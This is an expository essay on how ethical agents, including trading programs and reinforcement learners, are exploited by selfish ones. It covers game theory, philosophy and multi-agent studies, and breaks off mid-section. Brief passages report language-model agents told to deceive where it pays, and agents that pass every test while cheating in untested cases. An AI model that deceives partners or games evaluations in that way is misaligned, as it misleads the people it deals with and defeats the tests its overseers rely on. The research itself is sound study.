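# Exploitation of Ethical Agents by Unethical Ones, and Whether Sanctions, Reputation and Guilt Can Deter It

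## What does it mean for an ethical agent to be exploited?

An ethical agent follows rules that sometimes require it to give up money, time or effort. Another agent exploits it by benefiting from that conduct and giving nothing in return. Suppose two trading programs agree that the seller will translate some documents and the buyer will give it an hour on a computer that the buyer controls. Each program gives up 1 unit of value by providing its service and gains 2 from the service it receives. If both keep their promises, each ends up 1 ahead. The seller delivers the translation because its designers programmed it to honour agreements, but the buyer never provides the computer time. The buyer is now 2 ahead, and the seller is 1 behind.

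Philosophers and game theorists studied losses of this kind among people, firms and states long before anyone wrote a trading program. They use "agent" to mean anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, including a person, a company or a piece of software. Research on the ethics of AI has mostly focused on other problems. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) criticizes it for concentrating on single agents, such as how a robot or a car may harm people, or how an algorithm may produce biased decisions. In the swap, by contrast, the harm falls on the well-behaved machine and whoever it works for.

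### Exploitation and other losses

The seller acts under an ethical constraint, a rule that bars an agent from some actions even when they would benefit it. Here the rule is to deliver what one has promised. An unethical agent takes such actions whenever they benefit it. The label describes only conduct, so a program can be unethical without understanding right and wrong. Some studies use the term "selfish" instead, for agents that maximise only their own payoff. A selfish agent behaves honestly as long as honesty gives it a higher payoff.

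From here on, exploitation means gaining from another agent's cooperation while giving nothing back, leaving the cooperator worse off. Moral philosophers use the term more widely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and the victim may even benefit. In one of its cases, taken from John Locke, a merchant sells an anchor to the captain of a ship in distress for 5,000 pounds when the going rate is 100. The captain is presumably better off buying the anchor, so the complaint is about the price. The seller of the translation, by contrast, would have done better never to have met the buyer, and an observer can see this from the payoffs alone, without a theory of fair prices.

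An agent can earn less than it might have without being exploited. A shop that refuses to sell its customers' addresses gives up revenue, but nobody has taken anything from it. Two honest traders who complete the swap each finish 1 ahead, though each could have finished 2 ahead by cheating the other. Neither has exploited the other, but each gives up 1 unit by being ethical, which is a real disadvantage if their rivals are willing to cheat.

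### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

The swap is a case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the swap, cooperating means handing over what one promised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play a version of it 100 times at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who can each stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect).

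Four payoffs define the game:

- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect.
- S, the "sucker" payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. A player who defects gets T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both reason this way, each gets P when they could have had R.

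The two ends of that ordering matter most for an ethical agent. T > R gives the other player a motive to cheat, and P > S means the cheated player ends up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a defector who makes others worse off in this way a "foul dealer", as distinct from one who only shares in benefits without contributing to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a lone defector in the two-player game is always a foul dealer.

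The letters show only the order of the payoffs. To assign amounts, researchers often use the donation game, in which a player who cooperates gives up c to provide the other player with a larger benefit b. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) treats it as the most basic model of reciprocity. With b = 2 and c = 1, as in the swap, a player's payoffs are as follows.

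| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 1 (R) | −c = −1 (S) |
| Defect | b = 2 (T) | 0 (P) |

A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains exactly 1 in either column, whatever the other player does, because it avoids the cost c.

Suppose an unconditional cooperator, which cooperates whatever the other does, plays ten rounds against a defector, which always defects. The cooperator gives up 1 and receives nothing in every round, so it finishes at −10. The defector gains 2 in every round and finishes at 20. Two unconditional cooperators would have earned 10 each, and two defectors would have earned nothing. Exploitation therefore moves wealth from one agent to the other and also reduces the pair's total from 20, which two cooperators would have earned, to 10.

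The ten rounds also show the difference between the two kinds of loss. An unconditional cooperator paired with another earns 10 but could have earned 20 by defecting throughout, so it loses 10 by following its rule, although nobody exploits it. Paired with a defector, it again does 10 worse than if it had defected, but this time its partner takes the benefit of its cooperation and gives nothing back.

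In the standard game both players choose at once, whereas the seller of the translation moved first, but the order changes little. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help with the harvest. But the farmer asked to help today cannot make his neighbour return the help tomorrow and does not expect him to, so he stays at home. The farmers avoid exploitation by refusing to cooperate, but both lose their harvests. An agent whose rule is to help whoever asks cannot protect itself even by refusing.

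### Free riders in groups

In larger groups the usual model is the public goods game. Each player may contribute to a common pot, and the contributions are multiplied and shared equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. *Investment preference promotes cooperation in spatial public goods game* gives the payoffs for a group of n players with multiplier r. If k of the other players each contribute c, a contributor earns c(k + 1)r/n − c and a non-contributor earns ckr/n. Contributing c returns only cr/n to the contributor, so a player earns less by contributing whenever r is smaller than n.

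In a game with four players, each can contribute 1 to a pot that is doubled and split equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player gains 1, as in mutual cooperation in the donation game. If one player free rides, that player gains 1.5 and the others gain 0.5 each. With two free riders, the contributors break even and the free riders gain 1 each. With three, the only contributor loses 0.5 and each free rider gains 0.5.

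Being one of three contributors is still better than being in a group where nobody contributes. The three are still exploited, though, because the fourth member gains from contributions that it does not match. Since the victims may all gain overall, free riding is harder to notice than the broken swap. Researchers now run both games with language-model agents, which are large language models that choose actions and can deal with other agents. For instance, *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put such agents into both games under moral framings such as privacy protection and green production.

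### Repeated play and selection by success

An unconditional cooperator does badly over ten rounds against a defector because it ignores how the defector has played. When the same players meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, they can answer defection with defection. A single round allows only two strategies, but LaPorte and colleagues note that repeated play allows infinitely many. Some of these are used by conditional cooperators, which cooperate only with partners that cooperate or that they expect to cooperate. The best known is tit for tat, which copies the partner's previous move.

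Exploitation can eliminate ethical agents as well as lower their payoffs. In evolutionary versions of these games, strategies that earn more become more common, by inheritance or because others imitate them. Suppose eleven agents each play one round of the donation game with every other, and we average each agent's payoff per round. If all eleven cooperate, each earns 1. If one defects, it earns 2 and the ten cooperators earn 0.8. With five cooperators and six defectors, the cooperators earn −0.2 and the defectors 1. A last cooperator among ten defectors earns −1, while they earn 0.2. Defectors earn 1.2 more than cooperators in every mixture, so imitation always favours them. But the average payoff of the whole population falls from 1 to 0 as defectors replace the cooperators they benefit from.

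In the replicator equation, a standard model of this process, the share f of cooperators changes at the rate f(1 − f)(P_C − P_D), where P_C and P_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. In a very large population playing the donation game, P_C − P_D is −c at every value of f, so the share of cooperators keeps falling toward 0 from any starting point between 0 and 1. This result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and that nobody reacts to how a partner has behaved.

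Selection among artificial agents can happen in several ways. The owner of the translating seller may replace it with a program that earns more. Training can also remove the honesty from the existing program. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which an agent learns by trial and error the course of action that maximises a reward signal. If the seller's reward is its trading profit and its buyers never pay, it will learn to stop delivering. In some simulations, agents can also die from their losses. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) describes a world called BridgeWorld, where agents can starve and may beg one another for food, and warns that self-interested freeloaders would exploit selfless agents in a mixed population.

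### Barring actions or replacing goals

How much an ethical agent suffers depends partly on how its designers made it ethical. One method leaves the agent's goals in place but rules out some ways of reaching them. This fits the philosopher Peter Danielson's view, cited in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons*, that an agent counts as moral once it limits its own conduct to secure benefits that others share. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) built systems that optimise a task while following an ethical framework, and tested them in driving simulations. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, formalises the method as choosing the policy π (a policy says what to do in each situation) with the highest value V(π) among those that satisfy a moral principle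 ρ. The agent's loss from the constraint is then the highest value it could achieve without ρ minus the highest it can achieve with it.

Some constraints can matter more than others. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues) ranks moral norms, and *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that pursues its goals while violating its ethics as little as possible.

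The other method is to write moral good into the agent's reward, so that the agent no longer has a private aim for morality to hold in check. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a common view in reinforcement learning that treats moral good as one more goal, with its own reward function or a share in the overall one. They also distinguish categories such as right and wrong, which do not come in degrees, from good and bad, which do. A ban on certain actions works like right and wrong, while a moral reward works like good and bad, and when it is added to an ordinary reward, a large enough profit can outweigh it. For example, if an agent in the donation game values its own payoff plus a fraction w of the other player's, and cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, it cooperates only if w is above one half.

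If w is 1, the agent cares equally about both players, and each act of cooperation scores +1 by its own values, even against a defector. After ten such rounds its score is +10 but its payoff is −10. A designer who watches only the score will find nothing wrong, so exploitation has to be measured in material payoffs, whatever the agent has been taught to value. The constrained agent, by contrast, still wants the payoff and counts the −10 as a loss, so it has a motive to use any exit its rules allow. The translating seller must deliver what it has promised, but it can refuse to promise the same buyer anything more, or ask for the hour of computing first next time.

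The weakness of constraints is that an agent that still wants the payoff will use any gap in its rules. Chopra and Singh imagine a carmaker that listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements, which violates their privacy without breaking any stated norm. Moral goals cover such cases better, at least if the designers chose the goals well. But agents with moral goals can still face the dilemma. Two relief agencies with different good causes may each prefer that the other pay for a road they both need, and one can exploit the other as thoroughly as one selfish trader can exploit another.

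### Three ways to change the payoffs

Sometimes a designer can make cheating impossible. In the swap, an escrow service could have done this by releasing the documents and the computing hour only once it held both. Chopra and Singh call this kind of technical control regimentation. They distinguish it from regulation, which states the norms and leaves agents to comply. Where agents remain free to cheat, protecting an ethical agent requires making cheating less rewarding, and researchers have mainly studied sanctions, reputation and guilt as ways to do this.

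A sanction is a penalty that others impose on an agent for breaking a rule. Defecting in the donation game gains 1, so a penalty of more than 1 that reliably follows each defection gives cooperation the higher payoff. Reputation puts later benefits at risk, because a defector that saves 1 today loses the 2 it would have received from each future partner that hears of the defection and refuses to help. Simulated guilt is a penalty that designers program an artificial agent to impose on itself after it does wrong, with no claim that it feels anything. It lowers the agent's payoff from defecting even when nobody else has noticed.

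## Is exploitation an unavoidable cost of ethics?

An ethical constraint removes options, and removing options cannot raise an agent's best available payoff if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an agent's rules restrict it from a set of actions A to a smaller set A′. Every action in A′ is also in A, so the best payoff in A′ cannot exceed the best in A. An agent without the rules can sometimes do better, as in the donation game, where defecting always yields a higher payoff than cooperating.

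The argument holds even if the partner reacts to what the agent does. A buyer might pay honest sellers and boycott dishonest ones, but a selfish seller can deliver to get paid and earn as much as a seller whose rules require delivery. In that case, the constraint neither lowers nor raises the seller's payoff. A constraint raises an agent's payoff only if others can tell that the agent will not cheat and treat it better as a result. Whether ethical agents must lose therefore depends on what others can find out about them and on whether the same agents will meet again.

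### Hobbes on keeping promises among cheats

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people living without a government to enforce their agreements. He thought they could discover by reason certain rules, such as keeping promises and showing gratitude, that promote peace and so help everyone survive. But someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. Since the rules are meant to preserve life, Hobbes concluded that they cannot require this. People are always obliged to want the rules to take effect, but they are obliged to act on them only when they have enough security that others will do the same. Hobbes thought that anyone who has that security and still breaks the rules is seeking war.

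Hobbes applied this to the problem of who moves first. If two people agree that each will do something later, and no power can compel either of them, the one who performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". The program that delivers its translation before receiving any computer time is in this position. Hobbes held that any reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void, but only if the suspicion comes from something that happened after the agreement. A danger that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse him from performing. Hobbes also argued that people must keep their promises to known cheats, because any fault bad enough to cancel a promise should have prevented it from being made.

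Hobbes then considered the Foole, who holds that breaking a promise is reasonable whenever it benefits the breaker. The challenge concerns cases where the other side has already kept its side of the deal, or where a government can enforce it, so fear of being cheated is no excuse. Hobbes replied first that an act that could be expected to end in ruin is not reasonable just because luck makes it succeed. His second reply was that nobody can survive without allies, who will not knowingly accept a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. He can join or stay in a group only if its members are mistaken about him, which he cannot count on.

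This argument works well against a Foole who announces his views or whose cheating is likely to be discovered, but less well against one who keeps quiet and cheats only when discovery is very unlikely. It also depends on the cheat needing lasting allies, and a program that trades once with each of a million strangers may not need them.

Immanuel Kant would have denied that the danger of being exploited permits anyone to act unethically. He thought the duty to keep a promise does not depend on the consequences, so it still holds when others break their promises. In an essay of 1797 he held that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is in the house. Kant's test for a rule of conduct was whether everyone could follow it. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, recalls Kant's example of a trustee who is holding someone's money.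 If every trustee kept the money, nobody would make deposits and the practice would disappear. Hegel objected that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. Philipps makes the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two prisoners who both confess spend longer in prison than two who stay silent, but there is nothing inconsistent about both confessing.

Kant and Hobbes could agree on how much an agent loses by being honest among cheats, but they disagree about whether it has to bear that loss. A designer who follows Hobbes will write an exception for such cases into the agent's rules, while one who follows Kant will leave it out and accept some losses.

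### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that agents who care only about their own goals would choose to be bound by moral constraints. As MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who share it, because agents with this disposition get the highest payoff achievable in practice. Gauthier held that it is then also rational to act on the disposition. He called such an agent a constrained maximiser. It cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even if they have already moved and it could safely cheat them, and it defects against the rest. Someone who keeps promises only to protect their reputation is not a constrained maximiser, because they would cheat if nobody could find out.

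The advantage comes from being recognised. If agents were transparent, so that everyone could see everyone else's intentions, constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them. People are not transparent, but they can often predict what others will do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they are at least "translucent". Gauthier calculated how much visibility is enough, using payoffs of 1 for exploiting someone, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. These are the payoffs of the donation game (2, 1, 0 and −1) with 1 added and the result divided by 3, so his conclusion applies to that game unchanged.

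The calculation uses three quantities:

- p is the chance that two constrained agents recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate.
- q is the chance that an unconstrained agent exploits a constrained one when they meet, because it recognises its partner and its partner fails to recognise it.
- r is the share of constrained agents in the population.

In all other meetings both agents defect and get 1/3. A constrained agent meets another with probability r, and gains an extra 1/3 if they recognise each other. With probability 1 − r it meets an unconstrained agent, and loses 1/3 if that agent exploits it. An unconstrained agent gains an extra 2/3 whenever it exploits someone. The expected payoffs are therefore:

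- constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
- unconstrained: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained agent does better if rp > (1 − r)q + 2rq. The right side simplifies to (1 + r)q, so dividing both sides by rq gives p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population is constrained, constrained agents do better only when p, the chance that they recognise each other, is more than three times q, the chance that an unconstrained agent exploits them. If p is two in three and q is one in five, the ratio is about 3.3, and constrained agents do slightly better, with an average payoff of 0.411 against 0.400. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, the ratio has to exceed 11, because constrained agents rarely meet one another and so have few chances to make up their losses. Gauthier's argument therefore explains why an established group of honest agents would stay honest much better than it explains how the first few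 could survive.

Larger benefits make the condition easier to meet. For any b and c in the donation game, the same steps give p/q > [rb + (1 − r)c] / [r(b − c)]. If helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 10, and half the population is constrained, a p/q of just over 1.2 is enough.

The calculation shows that having the disposition can benefit a player, but not that the player benefits from acting on it once a partner has cooperated, when defecting would bring 1 and cooperating only 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention that it would benefit from ignoring. Gauthier answered that if a disposition is rational, so are the actions that follow from it. But a critic can agree that being trusted is useful and still say that it is best to be trusted and then cheat. The difficulty is more serious for people, who can change their minds, than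 for programs. A designer can fix a program's rule before it interacts with others, and other programs may be able to check the rule.

### Danielson's moral robots

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) treated the question as one of design. He built programs he called moral robots, which did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a program in this kind of contest may allow other programs to read and run its code. An agent can therefore test how its partner would respond before committing to a move. Each encounter is a single game, so hopes of later rewards cannot explain any cooperation.

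One of Danielson's programs approximates Gauthier's constrained maximiser, which cooperates with any partner that will cooperate with it. Danielson thought this was wasteful. An unconditional cooperator will help whatever happens, so helping it in return lowers the program's payoff by 1 and gains nothing. He preferred a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only if its partner would cooperate in response and would defect if it didn't. Philipps compares the constrained maximiser to a merchant who always charges a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who charges a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

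The four kinds of agent earn the following from one another with the donation game's payoffs. Each row shows what the agent on the left receives.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Defector | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Defector | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained maximiser | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

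The reciprocal cooperator never earns less than the constrained maximiser, and it earns 1 more against an unconditional cooperator. Gauthier replied that Danielson had created a "moral monster". Philipps reports that Danielson answered with an argument about evolution. Defectors can survive only by exploiting unconditional cooperators, so constrained maximisers indirectly sustain defectors by supporting unconditional cooperators.

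The table supports this. In a population with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, defectors and constrained maximisers, the unconditional cooperators earn 1/3 on average, while the defectors and constrained maximisers both earn 2/3. If reciprocal cooperators replace the constrained maximisers, the reciprocal cooperators earn 1 on average and the defectors still earn 2/3. The unconditional cooperators' average falls to −1/3, so they will die out sooner, and the defectors will then earn nothing.

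Philipps illustrates the objection with Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve. The same policy applied to people would get rid of the careless to deprive swindlers of an income. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. He also doubts that exploiting the trusting is always the more rational policy. A merchant known for overcharging the unwary has to bargain with everyone else, which takes time. He cites Max Weber's account of American department stores, which gave capitalism a strong push because customers could rely on their prices instead of haggling.

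Reciprocal cooperators also face a technical problem when they meet each other. Each needs to know that the other will cooperate only in return for cooperation, and Philipps argues that neither can safely go first. He suggests that two players following the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule does not settle what they should do. Danielson wrote an approximate reciprocal cooperator that does cooperate with copies of itself, and the last entry in the table assumes this version.

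A reciprocal cooperator exploits an unconditional cooperator exactly as a defector would. Danielson's work is good evidence that agents who can test each other first can cooperate in a single encounter without being exploited. It gives much less support to the idea that being more ethical makes an agent safer, since the most generous agent in the table has the lowest payoffs.

### Tit for tat and the chance of meeting again

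When the same agents meet repeatedly, they can judge each other by past moves without inspecting each other's rules. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which programs submitted by researchers played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Philipps, every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, was the simplest entry and won both tournaments. Danielson spent most of a weekend writing a program he was sure would beat it, but he failed.

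Tit for tat loses 1 to a defector in the first round and nothing after that, because both players then defect. Over ten rounds it scores −1, compared with −10 for an unconditional cooperator, and the defector scores 2 instead of 20. Tit for tat still scores less than the defector it plays, but two tit-for-tat players who meet earn 10 each. If a share f of the population plays tit for tat and the rest always defect, tit for tat earns 10f − (1 − f) on average and defectors earn 2f, so tit for tat earns more when f is above one ninth.

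How likely must another round be for cooperation to pay? Suppose that after each round there is a chance w that the players will meet again, and that one of them is playing tit for tat. If the other defects once and then returns to cooperating, it saves c immediately. In the next round, if there is one, its partner copies the defection and withholds b. After that both cooperate again. The defection therefore gains c and costs wb on average, so it does not pay if wb ≥ c, or

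w ≥ c/b.

Permanent defection leads to the same threshold. A player who always cooperates with tit for tat earns b − c in every round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who always defects gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore earns at least as much as defecting when w ≥ c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, the chance of another round must be at least one half, so the players must meet at least twice on average. Above this threshold, an agent that returns cooperation for cooperation loses nothing by being ethical with a tit-for-tat partner, because a selfish agent would also do best by cooperating.

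The result depends on nobody knowing which round will be the last. If the players know they will meet exactly ten times, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth round. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, people playing a long game of known length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. Even a slight chance that the other player is not perfectly rational can make it worthwhile to cooperate.

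Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first copies the retaliation, and they take turns defecting until another accident breaks the cycle. Each earns an average of 0.5 a round instead of the 1 it could have earned.

Tit for tat is also only one of many stable arrangements. Danielson points out in his later encyclopedia article, also called *Artificial Morality*, that tit for tat's success shows only that playing it is rational if enough others do. Infinitely many other strategies have the same property in repeated games. One is to defect every time, so a single tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each and never recovers it.

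### Programs that read each other's code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that cooperation can be stable in a single Prisoner's Dilemma if the players are programs that can read each other. In his example, two programmers each submit a program to decide whether to let the public use some of their disk space. Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If both programmers submit it, both programs cooperate. A programmer who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most P, which is less than R, so neither has a reason to switch.

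In the donation game, a programmer who gives up the freedom to cheat in this way gets 1, and one who keeps it gets 0. The argument from fewer options fails here because the partner responds to the rule itself. Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, programs like this can sustain every possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

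But *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that this method is fragile, because two programs that compare texts will defect against each other if they are written slightly differently. The paper replaces the comparison with mathematical proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The paper calls an agent unexploitable if no other agent can ever defect against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it will then never find a proof that a defector will cooperate.

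Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If there is a proof of S, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The proof system can establish this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S, and both copies will find that proof. The same method works between programs written in different languages, and even between some that use different proof systems.

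Barasz and colleagues also built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it exploits unconditional cooperators, as Danielson recommended. To defend this, they describe a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could have mutated to make the person much sicker but did not, so it can be seen as an unconditional cooperator in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody thinks the person should repay it by spreading it to friends. The example shows that some things that "cooperate" have no claim to anything in return, but it has little bearing on an honest trading program, because exploiting that program harms the person it works for.

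A program can also be designed to trust its partner unless it finds evidence against it, but such a program can be exploited. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. The suspicious program defects unless it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate, and the trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other. Duclaux and colleagues proved that two programs related in this way must make opposite moves when they meet. Since the suspicious program can't be exploited, it defects, and the trusting program cooperates and is exploited. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

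Other programs run their partner's code to see what it does. If both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever chooses an action. To avoid this, a program can cooperate unconditionally in a small fraction ε of cases and otherwise run its partner and copy the result. The chain of simulations then eventually ends, but a defector can exploit the program in that fraction of cases, for an average loss of εc. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's general result unless they have shared randomness, such as a coin flip that both can see.

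Barasz and colleagues caution that, in practice, their programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and the search for proofs may take impossibly long. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tried a less formal approach in which a language model writes the programs. They first tested whether language models could read the code of 239 existing programs and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names from the code.

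In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, then saw their opponent's program and wrote a new one for the next game. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some were told only to maximise their payoff, and some were told to deceive where it helped. The other agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. Over time the agents largely stopped writing programs that analysed code during play and settled on variants of tit for tat, which were simple and hard to exploit.

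Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can take the other player's coins, which lowers that player's payoff. Simple reciprocity is harder to program in this game. When the researchers simulated selection by payoff, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

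### Where ethical agents still lose

All these defences require either information about a partner or the prospect of dealing with it again. An ethical agent has neither when it meets a stranger only once and neither can inspect the other. If a share f of strangers cooperate, an agent that cooperates with all of them earns 2f − 1 on average, so it loses if fewer than half of them cooperate. A defector earns an average of 2f from the same strangers. The ethical agent can avoid the risk by refusing to deal with strangers, but it then gives up the gains from those who would have cooperated.

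An agent that goes first can be exploited even when the game is repeated. Tit for tat loses 1 to each new defector, so an agent that meets a hundred different defectors loses 100, unless it can learn their reputations beforehand. Splitting a deal into instalments reduces the risk. If the translating program sends a tenth of the documents at a time and waits for a tenth of the computer time before sending more, a cheat can take only a tenth of the work. Some risk remains, because the buyer has no reason to provide computer time for the last instalment.

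Disguise undermines defences that rely on reading a partner's character. If unconstrained agents pass for honest ones so well that they exploit constrained agents as often as constrained agents recognise each other, p equals q in Gauthier's calculation. The ratio p/q is then 1, but constraint requires a ratio above 2 even when almost everyone is constrained. Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result for programs. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes a different move, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. In their example, an agent can see only how its partner behaves in a set of tests, so the partner can pass every test and still cheat in any situation the tests did not cover. Such a disguised agent is the quiet Foole, whom Hobbes's reply did not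 address.

Finally, tit for tat and FairBot protect themselves by defecting, which some ethical rules forbid. How much an agent loses by not defecting depends on the rule. An agent that must keep every promise can follow Hobbes's advice and stop making promises to a cheat. If each round needs a new promise, the agent loses 1 over ten rounds, the same as tit for tat. An agent that must help everyone in need can't protect itself by withdrawing. For example, a hospital that treats all emergencies has to treat patients who could pay but never do, and it bears the cost each time they come back.

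In groups, withdrawing help can also hurt people who cooperate. If a member of a public goods game stops contributing because of one free rider, each of the other contributors loses as much as the free rider does. An agent that refuses to harm them this way will keep supporting the free rider unless someone else can exclude or punish it. The same is true of a learning agent whose reward for helping stays the same when its partner cheats.

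## Which moral rules leave a learning agent open to exploitation?

Danielson and Tennenholtz wrote out their agents' rules in full, but many artificial agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning. Such an agent estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation and increasingly picks the actions with the highest estimates, so a designer shapes its conduct by choosing what to reward.

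A designer who wants an ethical agent can therefore reward it for acting morally. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) tested how agents trained this way fare against a selfish learner.

### Five moral rewards

The five moral agents received the following rewards in each round:

- Utilitarian: its own payoff plus the other player's.
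- Deontological: −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- Equality: 1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff), which equals 1 when both players earn the same.
- Kindness: 5 for cooperating, and 0 otherwise.
- Mixed: β times the equality reward, plus 1 − β for cooperating. In the main experiments β was one half.

Each agent could see only the last move of each player. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, during which the share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to zero. The researchers ran every pairing 100 times. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were those of the donation game with 2 added to each: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 4 for the defector and 1 for the cooperator.

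The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. By the end it was exploiting the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents in 100% of runs. Only the equality agent avoided exploitation, because it also defected. The four exploited types always cooperated with each other, so a designer who tested them only against each other would not have seen that they could be exploited.

The formulas explain most of this. The table shows what each agent's reward would be in a round against a player that always defects.

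| Agent | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents get more reward for being exploited than for defending themselves, so more training will not teach them to defend themselves. The utilitarian agent's reward counts both players' payoffs equally, so helping a defector still increases it.

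The equality agent has a reason to defect against a defector, because cooperating would leave the two with unequal payoffs. But its reward is 1 whenever the payoffs are equal, even if both are low. Two equality agents therefore have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and they ended up defecting on each other in half of the runs. Equality agents also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to unfinished learning, since the equality agent slowly became cooperative when the experiment ran longer.

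Giving a kind agent some concern for equality did not protect it from exploitation unless equality dominated. In a single round against a defector, the mixed agent does better by defecting once β, the weight on equality, is above 0.625. In the experiments, it became more defensive only when β was very high.

### Why the deontological agent did not defend itself

The deontological agent's rule forbids defecting against a cooperator but allows defecting against a cheat. This is close to a conditional cooperator's rule, yet the selfish agent exploited the deontological agent every time.

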